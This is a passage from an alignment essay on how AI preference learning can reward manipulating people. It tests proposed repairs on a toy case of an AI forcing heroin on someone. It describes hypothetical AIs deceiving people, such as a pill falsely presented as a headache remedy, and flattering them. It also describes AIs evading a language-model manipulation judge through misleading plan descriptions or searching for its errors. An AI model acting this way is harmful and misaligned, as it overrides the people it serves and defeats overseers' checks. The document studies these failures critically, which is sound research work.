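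A company also need not base its training rewards on user ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a type of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave Claude a set of 360 invented prompts designed to invite harmful influence, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best answer from samples of different sizes. Choosing from larger samples did not make harmful influence much more or less common. This is some evidence that this preference model does not strongly reward harmful influence, but it also shows that the model did little to discourage it.

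Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, supplied the comparison that the Claude data lacked by randomly assigning people to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with the AI over eight rounds. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to the other AI. They also rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

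This is the clearest evidence from real people that the same answers can both change someone's attitude and earn more approval. But the researchers had set the AI to flatter people, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI would learn to flatter from ratings. Part of the gap may also come from the other AI, if it made people doubt themselves. Flattery also mostly confirms what people already want to believe, whereas H objects to the heroin beforehand.

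### Changing the minds of people who disagree

An AI with an incentive to change H would also need the ability to do it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including debating champions and professional fundraisers. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated their agreement again.

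In the experiments with debaters, the AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. Elite debaters raised it by 9.7 points, even after they had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

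The advantage seems to come from the amount of information an AI can deliver. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the speed and length of human replies, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

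The AI also changed how much real money people donated. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

These results support the claim that an AI could influence people, but not that it would choose to, because the researchers told the systems to persuade. Much of the persuasion may also have been legitimate, since someone who changes their mind after learning a relevant fact hasn't necessarily been manipulated. And the AI was far less persuasive than the kind Armstrong imagined, for which arguing with someone would be almost as reliable as forcing them. More than half of the people who had disagreed with the position still did not support it afterwards.

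Most of the effect on attitudes also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers also could not detect any effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one. But if a chatbot is rated at the end of a conversation, a change that lasts only until then can still earn it a thumbs-up.

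## Ways of tightening the bridging law, tested on the heroin example

When OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, it was trying to replace one bridging law with a better one. Researchers have proposed more thorough changes, both to the law and to what the AI does with its conclusions. We can test each on the heroin model, where, under the rationality law, an AI that can predict both of H's reactions scores forcing at 2 and refraining at 1.

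A repair should reverse that order. It also matters how much the designers must already know to apply it, and what useful help it prevents the AI from giving. The scores below for the heroin model extend Armstrong's numbers and are not his own.

### Ignoring what H does after a forced dose

The most direct fix is Armstrong's own correction from 2016, in which the AI assumes that a forced dose makes anyone seek more heroin. The AI therefore learns nothing from H's craving and refrains, since forcing scores about −1 and refraining scores 1.

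The designers' prior now has a lasting effect, which it lacked under the rationality law. Nothing H does shows how much H would value a forced dose, so the AI keeps whatever the designers believed about this. That is good if they were right, but if they had made $U(++,-)$ more than twice as likely as $U(-)$, the AI would force the heroin on H, and further observation of H would not change this decision.

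The repair covers only the acts that the designers list, and a single omission is enough to defeat it because the AI chooses whichever option scores highest. Suppose they list injections, but the AI can also put heroin in a pill and tell H that it is for a headache. H will crave heroin after the pill too, and the AI still applies the rationality law to that craving, so it concludes that H then strongly prefers heroin. The injection scores about −1, leaving H alone scores 1 and the pill scores 2, so the AI gives H the pill.

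A longer list of exclusions makes the AI less useful. If the designers exclude everything people do after receiving an opioid, an AI nurse can't learn from a patient who says the pain has stopped. If they exclude everything people do after the AI has acted without asking, an AI that makes someone an unexpected breakfast can't learn from their delight.

The AI can't work out from behaviour which acts belong on the list. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an intervention X that changes what a human, H, does, and gives three interpretations that all fit the change. X could be coercive brain surgery that overrides H's preferences. It could release H from annoying social obligations, so that H can pursue those preferences. Or it could switch which of two things gives H pleasure.

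Armstrong also looked for a measure that would make a list unnecessary. He first used a yes/no flag to record whether an AI had overridden someone. In *Rationality and overriding human preferences* he replaced the flag with his measure of regret, partly because regret can vary by degree.

But regret also counts H's ordinary mistakes, so an AI that had to keep regret low would have a reason to intervene whenever H forgot an umbrella. *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values* accepts that there is no clear way to separate "don't force people to act against their preferences" from "make sure people satisfy their preferences as fully as possible".

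### Putting the answer into a joint prior

Armstrong's joint prior over reward functions and policies lets designers say directly how they would interpret H's behaviour. Suppose they start with these figures:

- H has $U(-)$, seeks heroin desperately after a forced dose and mildly avoids it otherwise: 9%
- H has $U(++,-)$ and behaves in the same way: 1%
- H behaves in some other way: 90%

When the AI learns how H behaves, it discards the last line and rescales the other two to 90% and 10%. Forcing heroin on H then scores 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.7, and refraining scores 1, so the AI refrains. If the designers had swapped the 9% and the 1%, forcing would score 1.7 and the AI would force heroin on H.

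The first two lines predict the same behaviour, so no observation of H can change the ratio between them. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* Armstrong accepts that a joint prior is "essentially the same object" as the assumptions his theorem with Mindermann showed to be necessary. A joint prior is a convenient way for designers to express their normative assumptions, but they still need a source for those assumptions.

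In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong suggests examining people's mental processes. The Future of Life Institute (2019), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, described the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The AI does most of the inference about preferences, and people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining the results.

The agenda starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in their own mental model between situations that differ in one respect, such as walking down an alley where they might be mugged and taking another street. Armstrong defines these comparisons as the person's preferences, and says that this is a normative assumption. Defining preferences this way avoids the theorem because two people who behave identically can still think differently.

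The AI collects H's partial preferences around a particular time. It can ask H about hypothetical situations, but only briefly, because a long conversation might create the preference it was meant to discover. It then estimates how strongly H holds each preference and adds the preferences up, giving less weight to those about very unfamiliar situations.

H also has meta-preferences, or preferences about what to prefer, such as wanting to be more generous. These raise or lower the weights of H's other preferences. Suppose H is already an addict when the AI arrives. H's craving for heroin has a weight of 3 and H's wish to stay off it has a weight of 2, so giving H heroin scores 1. But H also wishes not to have the craving, and this meta-preference halves the craving's weight to 1.5, which lowers the score for giving H heroin to −0.5.

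In the original heroin case, the AI would collect H's preferences before deciding whether to force a dose. H would presumably say that they don't want heroin and don't want to become someone who craves it. The AI would not force the dose, because any craving it caused would arise after H's preferences were collected and so wouldn't count. This approach requires the designers to choose when to collect preferences and how to weigh them against each other.

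They would also need a way to tell which patterns in H's brain stand for an alley or for heroin. Armstrong proposed testing this by seeing how well the patterns predict what they are supposed to represent. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he also tried the procedure on a simple artificial agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, and came to suspect there was a cleaner way to combine them.

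A commenter on *A theory of human values* objected that Armstrong's approach would lock in people's values before anyone had worked out how to do philosophy well. Each person's own meta-preferences determine the result, so someone who has never reflected on their values would be stuck with whatever they happened to think at the time. An AI that followed such a person's preferences might also never suggest strawberries, even if the person would have come to love them.

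People may also reject the result simply because a machine has told them what they really want. Armstrong suggested that if the result was safe enough, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate them into accepting it. One reader replied that people who found out would trust the AI less and want to rebel even more. So even if the agenda succeeded, it might not rule out manipulation.

### Learning people's mistakes from data

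Designers who don't know how H errs could have the AI learn H's planner and reward function together. Rohin Shah reposted Armstrong's argument about irrational agents and summed up its conclusion about this idea as "Not without more assumptions." In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two assumptions that might be enough.

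They simulated people walking around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some of these people planned perfectly. Others were too tempted by nearby rewards, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a version that made random errors.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict people's moves from the map and the rewards, so it served as a learned planner. They then worked backwards through it to find the rewards that best explained someone's moves.

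In one version, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. In another, they gave it no true rewards but first trained it to imitate a perfect planner, and then let it adjust to the people it was observing. They judged each method by how much reward the AI could collect if it planned perfectly for the rewards it had inferred:

| What the AI assumes | Share of the possible reward, averaged over 12 types of people |
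|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67% |
| People are noisily rational | 80% |
| People plan as they did in the examples with known rewards | 90% |
| People are close to perfect planners, but the AI can learn how they differ | 86% |
| Nothing about how well people plan | 3% |

We would expect the last figure from the theorem, since the AI can't tell someone who seeks a reward from someone who tries to avoid it and fails. Learning people's biases did better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network also planned imprecisely. With people who planned perfectly, an exact model of planning achieved 98% and the two learned planners 86–87%. The exact model achieved only 9% with people whose only flaw was making random errors.

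Shah and colleagues concluded that AIs would need something between pure learning and a list of known biases "at least for the foreseeable future". Neural networks have improved much since 2019, so the loss of precision may matter less now, but an assumption is still needed because that need does not come from the network.

In the heroin case, an AI that starts by assuming near-perfect planning finds that $U(++,-)$ explains H's behaviour exactly. It has no prediction errors to correct, so it never learns that the heroin took control of H's behaviour, and it forces the dose on H.

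If the AI instead learns from examples with known rewards, what it learns depends on the examples. It will learn from examples about commuting and board games that people are fairly good at getting what they want, and will then apply this to the craving. It could learn that heroin takes over people's behaviour if the examples include addicts and somebody has recorded that they didn't really want the drug. But whoever records this has already made the judgement that the AI was supposed to learn. Shah and colleagues also assume that people plan in the same way in similar situations, so designers would have to decide whether being sober and being on heroin are similar enough.

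A bias can also make someone's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the AI doesn't learn which is larger. An optimist heads for the larger one. The AI can learn from that choice only if it has a good model of the optimism, just as it needs a good model of what heroin does to people to interpret H's craving.

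Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest narrowing the possible biases by assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention. This assumption could explain why a diner orders the first dish on the menu. It probably wouldn't help with the heroin example, because H's craving isn't caused by a lack of time to think.

Recent assistance games learn part of their human model too. AssistanceZero, a Minecraft system by Laidlaw and colleagues, extends the game-playing program AlphaZero with a neural network that predicts the human's actions and rewards. In a study with real people, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed to finish a building.

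The system assumes that what the person builds reveals the goal, which is sensible for someone halfway through building a roof. But better predictions would not help in the heroin case, because the AI already predicts H perfectly.

### Removing the AI's reason to change H

Designers could also leave the AI's beliefs about H alone and stop it from gaining anything by changing H. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) take this approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example.

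Their AI gets credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part of the world, $Z$. It scores an action $a$ as if $Z$ had developed in the way it would have under some default action $\bar{a}$:

$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})\right]$$

For example, suppose an AI gets a reward of 10 for reaching an ice cream before it melts and 1 for reaching it afterwards. Only the short path is fast enough, but someone is standing in the way. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate, the AI scores the short path as if the person were still standing there. Pushing them then gains nothing, so the AI takes the long path.

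Whether this works in the heroin case depends on what the designers mark as delicate. If they mark H's reward function, forcing the dose is still worth 2, because the AI believes that H has $U(++,-)$ whether or not it forces the dose. The counterfactual method from the career example fails for the same reason.

If the designers mark H's current attitude to heroin, with leaving H alone as the default, the AI must score a forced dose as if H still mildly wanted to avoid the drug. Forcing then scores −1 and refraining scores 1, so the AI refrains. To get this result, the designers must see the craving as something the drug does to H, although in the AI's model it is part of what H wanted all along.

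The AI then can't get credit for curing an addiction, because a cure also works by changing H's attitude to heroin. It has no reason to avoid causing an addiction either. If H needs a painkiller after an operation, and two drugs work equally well but one is addictive, the AI is indifferent between them. If H is already an addict for some other reason, the AI takes the craving as given and supplies the drug. Similarly, the AI in the ice cream example does take the short path if the person falls into the river by accident.

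Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive makes an AI safe only if the delicate part of the world is "stable", meaning that actions with some other purpose are unlikely to harm it. They found an unstable case in a simulated recommender system, in which users came to like whatever they saw. Their method slowed this drift in users' tastes without making the recommendations much less accurate, but it did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. They expect stability to be hard to prove in practice.

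A cruder way to weaken the incentive is to have the AI plan only a few steps ahead. This makes no difference in Armstrong's model, which has only one step, because forcing the dose already scores higher in that step. Planning less far ahead can help if the AI knows that H objects and scores each step by what H wants at the time, as in Bob's case. Suppose H rates the first forced dose at −1, each later dose at 2, and being left alone at 1 per step. Over $n$ steps, forcing scores $2n - 3$ and refraining scores $n$, so an AI that plans one or two steps ahead refrains, but one that plans four or more steps ahead forces the doses.

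Carroll and colleagues conclude that adjusting the horizon is useful but imperfect, because a shorter one can create new incentives to influence people. For example, if H rates a dose at 2 on the day and −5 the next morning, an AI that looks a week ahead would avoid giving it, while one that looks only to the end of the day would give it. A short horizon also rules out any help that is unpleasant at first, such as physiotherapy or support through withdrawal.

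### Asking a language model what counts as manipulation

Several of these repairs require someone to specify which acts override a person. People rarely have a definition, but they have written a lot about particular cases, and language models have learned from that writing. Designers could describe each of the AI's plans to a language model, ask whether the plan would manipulate H, and have the AI drop it if the answer is yes. This would almost certainly prevent the forced injection, which hardly anyone would defend.

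A language model can use information that the formal models leave out. The three interpretations of intervention X fit the same behaviour, but a description of what happened would usually show whether it was brain surgery or release from a social obligation. A language model could also distinguish Bob's conspiracy theories from Diana's exercise.

But the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on filtered conversations still learned from the harmful ones that the filter missed, and an AI that plans would search for such mistakes. If the language model wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, and the AI considers 10,000 ways of getting H to take heroin, about ten will pass, and the AI will choose the one that scores highest.

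The AI may also be able to influence the judgement through the way the action is described. The description "offer H a tablet for their headache" gives a language model no basis for rejecting the action if it omits what is in the tablet.

This method may not give the AI the normative assumption it lacked. Writing is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it. Even a model that perfectly predicted people's written judgements about manipulation would have learned only a fact about people. The designers make the normative assumption when they decide that the AI must act on those judgements.

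They also have to decide whose judgements count. Doctors, advertisers and addicts all write about what it is acceptable to do to other people, and they disagree. The developer's later training will favour some answers over others, and the wording of the question may change the answer in a close case. Each of these choices helps determine what counts as overriding a person, though the people who made them may have had other purposes in mind.

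I think a language model supplies the assumption but makes it harder to inspect. Anyone can read a list of forbidden acts and notice that it doesn't mention pills. To find the same gap in a language model, someone has to think to ask about pills. But the model may give a sensible answer about pills even if its designers never thought of them, which a list can't do.

### Aiming at something other than preferences

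All of these repairs still have the AI serve H's preferences in some form. Tan and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target for a general assistant, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change and conflict across contexts. They propose aligning an AI with standards that suit its social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and having all stakeholders negotiate those standards.

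In the heroin case, a good assistant doesn't inject people against their will. The AI may still believe that H has $U(++,-)$, but a high score for forcing the drug on H no longer justifies doing it. This seems an improvement, because the ban doesn't depend on inferring H's preferences correctly.

Designers must supply standards that cover unusual cases and say who may change them. Different roles also need different standards. A rule against giving anyone opioids would suit an office assistant but not an AI nurse, and "never act without consent" would stop an AI from helping someone who is unconscious. Tan and colleagues accept this and want many AI systems with different standards, not one system aligned with humanity's preferences as a whole.

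The AI still has to find out what the standards require. If it learns this from people's judgements, it needs an assumption about when those judgements are reliable, much as it needed one about H's choices. A good assistant also has to know what H wants for dinner, and Tan and colleagues still allow an AI to learn rewards in narrow tasks like this. The bridging law therefore remains, but a mistake in it does less damage if a separate standard forbids the worst actions. They present their paper as a critical review and a research programme, so it doesn't test whether an AI could follow such standards.

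*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) focuses on how an AI changes people's preferences over time. It distinguishes layers of preference, ranging from short-term wants to practical goals, commitments about what kind of person to be, and lasting values. Kanwal and Tran want the changes an AI causes to be coherent, based on sound beliefs, free of manipulation, and acceptable to the person on reflection. The changes should also leave the person more able to act for themselves.

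Forced heroin fails most of these criteria. It creates a short-term want that conflicts with H's other goals, and it leaves H less able to choose. The criteria also distinguish Bob's conversion from Diana's enthusiasm for exercise, although the two cases have identical ratings. Bob may approve of his conversion on reflection, but his new preference, unlike Diana's, rests on false beliefs.

But one criterion rules out manipulation, so the designers still need to define manipulation. They also need a way to measure whether someone approves on reflection, and Kanwal and Tran point out that asking about preferences can change the answers. For example, people rate a medical treatment more highly if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die, even when the numbers are equivalent. An AI could therefore get H's approval through its choice of words, unless the designers control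 how it asks.

The table gives the result of each repair in the heroin case:

| Repair | Does the AI still force heroin? | What the designers must supply | Useful help that may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore behaviour after a forced dose | No, unless it finds a method that isn't on the list | A list of every act that overrides a person | Learning from reactions to treatment or to unrequested help |
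| Joint prior | Depends on the prior | The probability of each reward function given H's behaviour | None, if the prior is right |
| Partial preferences and meta-preferences | Probably not | A way to read mental models, a moment to read them and a way to weigh them | Introducing people to things they don't yet want |
| Learn H's biases | Yes, unless the examples show that heroin takes over | Examples in which someone already knows what people want | Little |
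| Path-specific objective | No, if H's attitude to heroin counts as delicate; yes, if only H's reward function does | The delicate part of the world and a default action | Curing addictions and changing bad habits |
| Short planning horizon | Yes in Armstrong's model; sometimes no if H's first reaction counts against it | The number of steps | Anything unpleasant at first and good later |
| Language model as judge | Not by open force; possibly by a method the model fails to recognise | Whose judgements count, and an honest description of each plan | Acceptable plans that the model wrongly rejects |
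| Standards for the AI's role | No, if the standards forbid it | Agreed standards and a way to interpret them | Help that the standards fail to allow for |
| Governing how preferences change | No, if the criteria work as intended | Measures of reflection, sound belief and manipulation | Changes that people would welcome but that fail a criterion |
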